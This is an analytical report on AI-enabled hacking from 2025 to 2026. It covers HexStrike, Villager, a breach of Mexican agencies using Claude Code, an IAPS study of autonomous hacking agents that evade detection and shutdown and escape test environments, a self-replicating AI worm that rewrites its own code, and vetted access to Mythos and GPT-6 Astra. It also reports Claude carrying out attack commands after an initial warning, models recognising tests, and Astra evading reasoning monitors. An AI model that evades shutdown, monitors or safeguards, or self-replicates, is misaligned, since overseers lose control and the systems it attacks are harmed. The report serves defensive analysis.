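HexStrike-AI is a free, open-source scaffold that lets models such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT operate more than 150 security tools. Version 6 came out in August 2025. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that about two weeks later, the security company Check Point found criminals on underground forums discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment. Check Point warned that it could cut the time needed to write an exploit from days or weeks to under ten minutes. That figure comes from the attackers, as Check Point acknowledges, and they have reason to exaggerate.

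The tool's developer, Muhammad Osama, did not answer SC Media's questions. On LinkedIn, the project replied that it had built the framework "to empower defenders, red teams, and researchers". On GitHub, Osama describes himself as an experienced security researcher and red-team specialist (someone who simulates attacks for a client) who works at a firm called Lyrie.ai. None of this suggests a link to a government, but state-linked hackers used his work. Besides APT31's use of HexStrike, Google found a suspected Chinese group running it together with Strix, another open-source hacking scaffold, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google did not report that either attack succeeded.

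Villager's origins are less clear. In *Cyberspike Villager*, Regalado and Rousseau (September 2025) traced it to Cyberspike, a name that first appeared in 2023 on a web domain registered to a company in Changchun, China. They found no website for the company and no sign of ordinary business. An earlier Cyberspike product for testing security contained AsyncRAT, a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers, and plugins for spying through webcams and recording keystrokes. According to The Hacker News (2025), the person who uploaded Villager had played for HSCSEC, a Chinese team in capture-the-flag contests, where hackers solve security puzzles. None of this shows that the Chinese government directed the work.

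Villager combines the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An operator describes the goal in plain language, and Villager plans the steps and revises the plan when a step fails. It runs its tools in temporary environments that delete themselves and their logs after 24 hours. A tester might want a clean machine each time, but the deletion also destroys evidence. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so a user with enough computing power could run Villager on a private copy without any provider seeing the requests.

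Regalado and Rousseau work for Straiker, a company that sells AI security products. They counted 10,030 downloads of Villager in two months and warned that criminals and state groups might adopt it, as they had Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool. Download counts include curious researchers and automated copying, so they show little about actual use. Straiker also found Villager on VirusTotal, a site for scanning suspicious files, and took this as proof of real-world use, but an upload proves only that somebody had a copy. Straiker did not identify a victim, so Villager is better evidence of what anyone could download in 2025 than of what attackers did with it.

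### The breach of Mexican government agencies

The best-documented misuse of a commercial coding agent from this period apparently did not involve a state. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported the first findings, which Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, published in February. The attacker told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker. According to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, the attacker first posed as a participant in a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws. Claude ran about 75 percent of the commands on the agencies' computers.

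Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a press report saying that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later carried out thousands of commands. Gambit says the attacker took 195 million identities with tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records, according to Live Science. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the identity count must include duplicates, companies or people who have died. Among the alleged victims, the state government of Jalisco said only federal networks had been affected, and the national electoral institute denied any breach, according to Dataconomy.

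Accounts differ on who carried out the attack. Check Point Research (2026) describes a financially motivated crime by a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. None attributes it to a government. Check Point Research finds the attack similar in design to GTG-1002 but much better documented. Gambit's researchers recovered material from the attacker's servers, whereas the public knows about GTG-1002 only through Anthropic.

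So one person, or a few, breached nine agencies using the same general method that a supposedly state-sponsored group had used to get into a handful of organisations. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* cites Amazon's finding that a Russian-speaking hacker used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. Criminals used the first zero-day exploit that Google found and believed had been developed with AI. States are clearly not the only misusers, but it is harder to judge whether they are the main ones, because a competent intelligence service is less likely to get caught than a criminal who leaves evidence on a server.

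### Bans, classifiers and shared indicators

Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A ban cuts off access to the model but does not recover stolen data, and the group still has its scaffold, which it can probably connect to another model. New accounts are also easy to open, especially for a group with software to do it.

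Providers therefore try to catch misuse earlier with classifiers, programs that scan requests and flag or block suspicious ones. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks early. By June 2026 its most capable models immediately blocked some requests, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft. Customers whose work could serve either attack or defence had to complete a verification programme, a form of the vetted access used for the strongest hacking models from April 2026. Google used what it learned from disabled accounts to train Gemini to refuse similar requests. Gemini had already refused some requests from UNC795.

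Sharing indicators helps other defenders find the same intruder, including one who has moved to another company's model. Anthropic shared its indicators privately, which keeps the attackers from learning how they were detected. However, organisations outside the sharing agreements do not receive them, and independent researchers cannot check the attribution.

Providers also sometimes fail to detect misuse. Check Point (2026) notes that in the Mexican case, researchers learned what had happened only from the attacker's servers. Anthropic then investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts.

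### Which users are dangerous

The methods that hid GTG-1002 were a particular problem for classifiers because they made every request look like ordinary security work. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for better signs of danger in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 observed actions by technique using ATT&CK, a standard public catalogue of what attackers do. Then they gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. They added these components instead of multiplying them so that an account would still score high if, for example, it had produced working malware but had no known victim.

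The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score, at 0.27, and accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in risk. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the scaffold, which let the model link the stages of an attack and act on its own findings.

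They expect the scaffold to become the best way to identify dangerous users. For now, users' requests still help a good deal. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, and no other technique was as strong a marker. But such hands-on requests are becoming more common among less skilled users too. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, perhaps partly because Anthropic got better at detecting them. If everybody asks for the same things, requests will no longer help identify the dangerous users.

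The argument for the scaffold rests largely on one campaign and on a score that Anthropic designed. Because the score counts the model's contribution, a user whose scaffold has the model do most of the work will tend to score high. The data also cover only people whom Anthropic caught. Still, the practical advice is sound, since a classifier that judges one request at a time will miss an attack split into harmless-looking requests. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous steps and unusual use of connected tools.

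All of this depends on the attacker using a model that the provider runs. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that UNC6508, a suspected Chinese espionage group, has begun running AI models inside cloud systems it has already breached. The victims supply the computing power, and outsiders have much less chance of seeing what the models do.

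## Early 2026: forecasts of fully autonomous hacking and the choice of what to publish

An attacker who runs a model on victims' machines no longer depends on a provider, but in the state campaigns known by early 2026, people still chose the targets and approved the important steps. In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a study by Ee, Rosen and colleagues of hacking systems (HACCAs) that would not need people for this. They thought the first HACCAs could become feasible between 2028 and 2030, and that governments would probably have them first.

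### What a HACCA would have to do

An agent qualifies as a HACCA if it can attack a well-defended network in many stages, over weeks or longer, without supervision. Ee and colleagues set the minimum standard at the third of RAND's five classes of attacker, the level of a criminal gang. Groups at this level, such as the one that attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, run planned campaigns and can do serious damage. The system that GTG-1002 built around Claude would not have qualified, because its operators approved each major step and had to check the model's output.

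A HACCA also has to keep itself running, and the study divides this into five "core tactics":

1. setting up and maintaining the machines it runs on;
2. coordinating its many copies;
3. acquiring computing power and money;
4. avoiding detection and shutdown;
5. improving itself as defenders adapt.

A human operator could do some of this work, for example by setting up the machines beforehand. But every time a person steps in, investigators have another chance to find out who is behind the attack. A spy agency that wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to give its AI agent more independence and less supervision.

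For a HACCA, keeping itself running looks harder than breaking into systems. The weights of a large open-weight model take up about 150 to 800 gigabytes, around 100,000 times as much as a large piece of ordinary malware, and they run on specialised chips whose activity defenders can notice. Ee and colleagues guess that the first HACCA would need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips. If it relied on a commercial model provider instead, it could lose its model as soon as the provider closed the account. In one set of tests, agents could operate cloud services but failed every identity check, so a HACCA might also struggle to rent chips legitimately.

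### Why states would build one

Autonomous hacking would appeal to states mainly because it would require fewer skilled people. An intelligence service now has to keep experts working for months or years to hold a position inside an enemy's network, which limits how many positions it can hold and makes it reluctant to risk any of them. If agents did this work, the service could hold more positions and risk losing some. Ee and colleagues give Russia as an example of the labour problem, since it began its 2022 invasion of Ukraine with an unprecedented volume of cyberattacks but had no standing force large enough to keep up the pace.

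HACCAs would also help with espionage, which makes up about 60 percent of publicly attributed state cyber incidents in one dataset. An agent inside a network could read what it found and send back only the valuable parts. North Korea, which stole more than $2 billion in cryptoassets in 2025, could automate its thefts. HACCAs would be less useful for making threats, because a state has to show what it can do to make a threat credible, and the victim can then find and close the way in. Between 2000 and 2014, cyber operations won political concessions in only 4 percent of the interactions between rival states that researchers studied.

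According to the study, even a leading intelligence agency cannot build the best general-purpose models on its own. It would have to work with a domestic AI company, which is the mildest form of commandeering, or steal a foreign model. An agency that stole a model would still need experts to adapt it. Ee and colleagues think this would be difficult for Russia because so many of its specialists have left during the war.

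They also expect government contractors to be early users and worry about how closely anyone would supervise them. Hackers from APT41, a Chinese contractor group, have attacked video game companies with ransomware for their own profit.

The great powers might still decide not to build a fully autonomous system. Ee and colleagues estimate the early cost at tens of millions of dollars, and the advantage might last only months before others caught up. An unreliable agent could also do more harm than good. The United States and China might prefer separate components that are easier to control, such as an agent that only maps networks. This could give a state much of the benefit while keeping people in charge of the most important decisions.

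### Fear of escalation and the nuclear scenario

Ee and colleagues expect states with HACCAs to damage one another more often, but not severely enough to start a war. The historical record supports this view. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, caused billions of dollars in losses worldwide, and no government treated it as grounds for war. States know how much harm armed conflict would do them, and they have diplomatic channels for calming a crisis. Indiscriminate attacks can also hurt the attacker, as NotPetya did when it hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

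That record comes from a period when serious attacks were expensive and people made the important decisions. It is a weaker guide when attacks are cheap, and it applies only to attackers who fear retaliation. Criminals fear retaliation less than governments do, and an agent that nobody controls may not consider it at all.

The study's nuclear scenario begins with an accident. Armed forces increasingly run conventional and nuclear operations over the same satellites and networks. If a state sent an agent against an enemy's conventional forces, the agent might spread into the nuclear command system, or the enemy might think it had. During a crisis, the enemy could take this for the start of a disarming strike and feel pressure to launch its weapons before losing them. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves little time to find out whether an intrusion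 was accidental.

HACCAs would raise this risk by making attacks on military systems more frequent and by failing less predictably than ordinary malware. However, a senior American commander has called the present cyber threat to US nuclear command "fairly minimal", because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected, though modernisation is adding connections. Ee and colleagues describe the scenario as highly uncertain and do not give it a probability. They consider states with weaker intelligence services more likely to cause such an accident, since those states cannot tell which enemy systems have a nuclear role.

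### When a state's agent stops being its tool

A state could also lose control of its own agent. The study's three causes of such a loss are much the same as those in the Just Security article from the first section. Ee and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story set in 2029. An American intelligence agency tests a prototype, which finds a flaw in its test environment and escapes into a classified network. The agency thinks it has removed it, but months later something that behaves the same way starts attacking cloud providers in America and China.

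Agents did leave their test environments later in 2026, although those agents belonged to commercial laboratories. To become a lasting independent threat, an agent would also need its own weights, which it could have only if the operator had given them to it, they were already public, or it stole them. It would then have to pay for or steal enough computing power, keep its goals as it changed, and defeat any off switch. According to the study, early HACCAs would probably fail at some of this and die out. In a milder version, rogue agents persist as "roaches of the internet", a nuisance that constant policing keeps in check.

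In the study's worst case, an agent that a state had ordered to disrupt an enemy might continue after the state lost control of it, without the fear of retaliation that had restrained the state. A weak or hostile government might shelter the agent in return for money or intelligence, as militias in Myanmar protect scam centres. The study calls that possibility highly speculative, since the agent would need considerable diplomatic skill and the trust of people with good reason to fear it.

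### Four layers of response, mostly untested

Ee and colleagues do not expect any single defence to stop a HACCA, so they propose four layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Keep the ability away from malicious users for longer | Guarded weights, restricted access | Scaffolds are small and easy to steal, and open-weight models keep improving |
| Defend | Leave fewer weaknesses to attack | Automated discovery and repair of flaws, AI penetration testing | Many owners are slow to install repairs |
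| Detect | Notice an agent at work | Behavioural signatures, shared incident reports, decoy machines | No provider can watch a model that the attacker hosts |
| Disrupt | Slow or stop an active agent | Identity checks for cloud customers, cutting off computing power | Copies may run in several countries, and broad shutdowns harm bystanders |

The defend layer has the most evidence behind it. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, autonomous systems found 86 percent of the artificial flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 68 percent of them. Each task took 45 minutes and cost $152 on average. But a repair helps only if the software's users install it. An industry study from 2024 found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using, while attackers began exploiting newly disclosed flaws after five days on average. Finding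 flaws faster could therefore leave slow organisations, such as hospitals and regional utilities, worse off for a time.

Decoys have worked well in early experiments. In one, agents based on language models spent about 90 percent of their commands on fake resources. It is unclear whether more capable agents would fall for them as often. The study also considers whether defenders could take control of an agent by exploiting its vulnerability to planted instructions. The authors are sceptical, because the defender would have to guess where an unknown agent would look, and the most reliable methods require access to its weights.

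The paper describes many of the measures as "largely theoretical or untested" and presents its examples as starting points for research. The following month, companies gave the delay layer an early practical test when they began restricting access to their strongest hacking models.

### Safeguards for those who build them

Ee and colleagues think a ban on HACCAs is unlikely to succeed, since states have argued about autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years without agreeing to ban them. They instead propose conditions for building and using HACCAs. Developers should work at RAND's security level SL4 or SL5, inside isolated copies of real networks. They should also protect the training data, because an adversary who alters as little as 0.1 percent of it may be able to change a model's behaviour significantly. Finally, they should test whether the agent pursues its operator's goals,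 which is becoming harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was noticeably better at recognising tests than earlier models.

A stealthy agent may have no contact with its operator after release, so most safeguards must be deployed with it. One proposal is a second, simpler model, running on separate weights, that monitors the first for signs of tampering or odd behaviour and can shut it down. Another is a hidden off switch that only the operator knows how to trigger. An enemy who found the switch could disable the agent, and one who found a way to redirect it could capture the agent. A switch that was hard for enemies to reach might also fail when the operator needed it. The study advises setting automatic shutdown to trigger too readily, which would cause some missions to fail. An intelligence service may be unwilling to accept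 that.

The remaining safeguards are political. A president or minister would approve high-risk operations after a written risk assessment, and a legislative committee would oversee them. States would promise not to use such agents against hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems. Ee and colleagues consider the use of HACCAs in high-risk cases probably unjustifiable if the operator cannot meet the standards. It is doubtful that any state could have met them in early 2026, because RAND had judged SL5 out of reach for everyone only two years before and researchers had not yet shown that the onboard safeguards work.

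### Checking the estimate of 2028 to 2030

The forecast relies on a measurement called the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives a model tasks that human experts have timed and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. This length has grown roughly exponentially, so one can estimate when it will reach a given target:

time = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

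Ee and colleagues set the target at one month of human work, which they count as 192 hours. They ran the calculation once with METR's software tasks and once with hacking tasks measured by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The first two rows of the table reproduce their results. The other rows start from METR's later estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and use a stricter target of 320 hours, or eight 40-hour weeks.

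| Starting point | Target | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Time needed | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks: 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 192 hours | 4.9 | 7 months | 34 months | Late 2028 |
| Hacking tasks: 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 192 hours | 7.2 | 8 months | 57 months | Spring 2030 |
| Software tasks: 16 hours, March 2026 | 320 hours | 4.3 | 8 months | 35 months | Early 2029 |
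| Software tasks: 16 hours, March 2026 | 320 hours | 4.3 | 4 months | 17 months | Summer 2027 |

The arithmetic behind 2028 to 2030 is sound. The result depends mostly on the doubling time, because a target twice as long takes only one more doubling to reach. AISI estimated in May 2026 that METR's horizon, measured at 80 percent reliability, was doubling about every four months. At that pace, even the hacking row would reach its target in late 2027. The study's range therefore now looks late if the faster trend continues, but about right if progress returns to its earlier pace.

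These dates are estimates of when a model might complete month-long tasks in a test, so they are weak evidence about when a HACCA will exist.

These figures are for 50 percent reliability, and a HACCA needs more. Some steps in an intrusion allow only one attempt, because a failure alerts the defenders. An agent that succeeded at each of ten such steps 95 percent of the time would get through all ten only about 60 percent of the time. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon of the December 2025 model falls from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes. Using the 55-minute horizon in the first row moves the date from late 2028 to mid-2030.

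The tests also leave out much of what a HACCA must do, including staying hidden for months, coordinating many copies and responding to defenders who fight back. A HACCA would arrive only when the last of its necessary abilities was good enough. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer through its screen, as a person does. If those tasks were the bottleneck, the same formula would add about three to four years, assuming horizons double every seven months.

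Other considerations point to an earlier date. An attacker can often retry cheaply, so a low success rate may be good enough. If an attempt costs $20 and works one time in fifty, each success costs about $1,000, which is trivial for a state. A good scaffold can also raise a model's performance without any change to the model, as ARTEMIS did with GPT-5. And many stages of an ordinary intrusion are short. Intruders take about 48 minutes on average to move from the first machine to a second, and about three days to steal data. The whole campaign lasts much longer, though. The 2020 SolarWinds espionage operation took 9 to 15 months.

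METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point in the last two rows is also uncertain. The extrapolation is a reason to prepare before 2030, but a government cannot use it to determine which year to prepare for.

### Two experiments in self-replication

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, provided some evidence about abilities that the time horizon doesn't measure by testing whether an agent could break into another machine and copy itself there. Within a year the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent. If each copy had a single attempt at the next machine, a chain of five copies would succeed about 35 percent of the time at the newer rate and almost never at the older one. The target machines were poorly defended, so the result shows that agents have learned the sequence of steps but is much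 weaker evidence that they could do the same in a well-defended network.

A group at the University of Toronto went further and built a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by fixing the flaws they used. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, uses an open-weight model to work out an attack for each machine it meets. The model is small enough to run on one graphics processor. When the worm takes over a machine with such a processor, it runs the model there, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to that machine. The attacker pays nothing for the added computing power, and no company can cut off access to the model.

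Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices. Nobody guided it, and it started with no knowledge of the network.

| Average per run | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines brought under full control | 23.1 of 33 (70 percent) |
| Machines on which the worm installed a copy | 20.4 of 33 (62 percent) |
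| Generations of copies | 5.1, with a maximum of 7 |

The paper puts the share of the network under full control at 73.8 percent. That figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of weaknesses, so the share of machines under full control is slightly lower.

The worm also read published security advisories while it ran and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. Owners take 55 days to repair half of their critical flaws, so a worm that can use an advisory within days would find many of them still open.

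Guan and colleagues think small models did poorly at hacking in earlier studies mainly because they lacked knowledge. Their scaffold supplies the relevant facts at each stage and stops the model from repeating failed attacks. If they are right, some models that evaluators judged too weak to be dangerous may only have lacked a suitable scaffold. A state could then use an ordinary open-weight model and would not need to steal a frontier laboratory's weights.

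The experiment was easier than a real attack in several ways. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran active defences. Machines outside the target network supplied the initial computing power. The researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. It was therefore well short of a HACCA, which has to survive in a defended network. It did show working versions of three of the five core tactics by setting up its own machines, coordinating its copies and acquiring computing power. It stole that power, so it never faced the identity checks that had stopped other agents.

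Several times, the worm rewrote parts of its own code when an attack or a replication attempt failed. Because it might defeat any control placed inside the machines it occupied, the researchers put their controls in the software that runs the virtual machines, out of the worm's reach. Those controls blocked outgoing traffic by default, simulated internet access using stored files, and prevented the worm from starting anywhere outside the test network.

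### The dispute over publication

Guan and colleagues described the worm's general design and results but left out parts of its reasoning process, its tools and other details that would help someone rebuild it. Before releasing the paper, they consulted their university and informed several Canadian government bodies. They plan to publish the test network and their containment methods, and are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request the worm's code.

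The case for withholding is stronger here than it was for most earlier hacking research. A researcher who finds a flaw can give the software's maker time to fix it before publishing, but no single fix would stop a worm that generates a new attack for each target. The worm also runs on an open-weight model, so no provider could cut off its access. By contrast, when Kang and his co-authors withheld their GPT-4 agent's instructions in 2024, OpenAI could still have closed the account of anyone who misused a copy. Published scaffolds, like stolen ones, may also become more dangerous as models improve.

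The first objection is that the most useful information is already out. Readers now know that a small model and a well-designed scaffold are enough, and a capable intelligence service could probably build its own version from there. Withholding would mainly slow down less capable states and criminals, though that may still be worth doing. In an illustrative timeline from Ee and colleagues, HACCAs begin with the United States and China, reach countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea one to three years later, and come within reach of skilled individuals after three to seven years. Each extra year helps defenders if they use it to prepare.

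Secrecy also prevents other researchers from fully checking the result or testing defences against the worm itself, so they have to trust the team's own account. Vetted access would reduce this problem, but a state could obtain it by putting forward a scientist with genuine credentials.

The opposing case starts with what defenders need. They can't learn to recognise an autonomous attacker without studying one, and Ee and colleagues suggest running early versions in controlled settings to record how they behave. Such agents could also make penetration testing affordable. A test by human experts can cost tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars, more than many of the most exposed organisations can pay. XBOW, which sells an AI tester, reported in 2024 that its system matched an expert with more than 20 years' experience on about 100 challenges, taking 28 minutes where he took 40 hours.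 The comparison is the vendor's own and used prepared exercises, but it shows why defenders want these tools. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses.

This argument justifies building the agents, but it does not settle whether to publish them. The ARTEMIS team published their code partly to help defenders. The Toronto team also want defenders to have the knowledge, but would give the code only to people they had checked. The two positions are closer than they look, because ARTEMIS is a tool for human testers and ran under supervision, whereas the worm was built to spread without any. The disagreement is sharpest over the tools in between, which run by themselves but have an obvious defensive use. State-backed groups began using one of these, the free tool ARTEX, in autumn 2026.

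Controlled sale has a mixed record as a compromise, since it slows a tool's spread without stopping it. The maker of Cobalt Strike, the commercial testing tool, restricted who could buy it and worked with police to remove pirated copies. The security firm Mandiant still found Cobalt Strike in 28 percent of the intrusions it observed in 2021 and about 15 percent in 2022.

### What researchers fear from states

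Researchers who build hacking agents say less in print about states than about misuse in general. The ethics discussion in the worm paper covers the research team, the public and other researchers, and its concern is "malicious actors" of any kind. Guan and colleagues treat governments partly as allies. They told Canadian authorities about the work and invited other governments to contact them. They also asked the university for help defending their equipment. Happe and colleagues worried that stronger prototypes could be used for crime.

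The fear of states, especially their spies, is clearer in the interviews for RAND's two studies of AI laboratories in general. The risk is greater for a university group, which is usually open to visitors and students from many countries and spends a small fraction of what a frontier laboratory spends on security. Like any scaffold, the worm's code would also be easy to copy. Withholding it from publication keeps it from criminals and casual imitators, but a state can still try to steal it, and the vetting process offers no protection against theft.

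## April 2026: restricting access to the strongest hacking models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic went further than the Toronto researchers, who withheld the code of one worm. It offered an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as its reason.

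Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its skill with code, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find the weaknesses in it. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of zero-days. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, these included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to produce attacks overnight and had working ones in the morning.

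Attackers usually exploit new flaws faster than software owners install repairs, and early access gives the owners a head start. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have caused chaos. Willison (2026), an independent developer, also supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. But Anthropic gave up less than the announcement suggested. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company had never formally planned to put this version on general sale.

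### The 32-step simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI had also built a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first surveying the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

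Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, and a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent would fit the result. The network was an easy target, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

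Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. At the price Anthropic set for its partners, those tokens cost $2,500 if the model only reads them and $12,500 if it writes them all. With about one success in three attempts, each success would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, or less with discounts for repeated text. Twenty hours of a human tester's time, at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues paid, would cost $1,200. For a single attack, a state with skilled staff would have done better to use its staff. The model would be worth more to a state that wanted hundreds of attacks and did not have enough people.

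The AI Security Institute soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, that the first version had failed.

### Who received Mythos

*Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the programme, lists eleven outside launch partners: Apple, the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers Broadcom and Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Participants could use the model through Anthropic or the cloud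 services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the new members worked in fields such as power, healthcare and communications, but that Anthropic declined to name them.

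### How a vetted user gets in

OpenAI launched a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and in April began expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI publishes the terms for organisations, so readers can follow the process step by step.

An organisation describes itself and the work it wants to do, and then its representative shows a government identity document. Individuals can apply too. Willison notes that they send a photo of their ID, which an outside company, Persona, processes.

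Approved users may use the model only for defensive and authorised security work. The terms forbid breaking into systems without permission, stealing passwords and helping sanctioned organisations. A customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse. The customer must also cover the cost of any claims resulting from a breach of these terms, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. Government users have a separate tier, which also excludes offensive operations.

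To make accounts harder to steal, OpenAI began requiring phishing-resistant logins in June 2026 for individuals with access to its most permissive models. In phishing, an attacker tricks someone into typing a password into a fake page. In September, OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for all individual accounts in Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders.

OpenAI needs to log what users do in order to notice misuse. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it warned that it might limit access for customers who do not let it keep their data. It also said it may know less about who is using the model and why when customers reach it through another company's platform. If OpenAI finds a violation, it can suspend the customer at its sole discretion. Anthropic offered Mythos through three outside platforms, so it may have the same problem seeing who its users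 are and what they are doing. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card's chapter on hacking, reports that Anthropic monitors use with probes, small classifiers that watch for signs of prohibited activity.

Users who pass stricter vetting get looser safeguards. The table is based on OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026).

| Level | Intended use | Response to a request for a working exploit of a published flaw |
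|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, open to all | General work | Refuses, and offers safe help such as a check for affected software |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Most defensive work | Writes one for a test system, but refuses to run it on a live target |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised penetration testing and similar work | Also prepares an attack on the live target |

In OpenAI's example, the user names the live target but offers no proof of permission to attack it. The vetting and the contract have to ensure that the work is lawful, because the model may not do so at the top access level. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Anthropic gave the public no access to its model, while OpenAI sold the public a model that was nearly as capable as GPT-5.5-Cyber but refused more requests.

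In August OpenAI divided the scheme into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for specialists who need its dedicated hacking models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model carried out requests for advanced attack techniques. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them, the Blue version completed 2.0 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95 percent. Preventing misuse in the riskiest work therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI correctly judging who should have access to Red.

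### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, more tightly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated it "Critical" for hacking, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI defines the level as the ability to find unknown flaws and build ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

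OpenAI released Astra two days later, but the public version helps only with defensive tasks, such as checking code for flaws, and will not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got access to its full hacking abilities first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and that OpenAI would not name the other members.

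The public version's safeguards are a weaker barrier than withholding the model. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI also uses classifiers, investigates suspicious accounts and applies stricter refusals to users it considers risky, so an attacker cannot simply keep asking. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to, which makes those monitors less dependable.

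### A way in through a contractor

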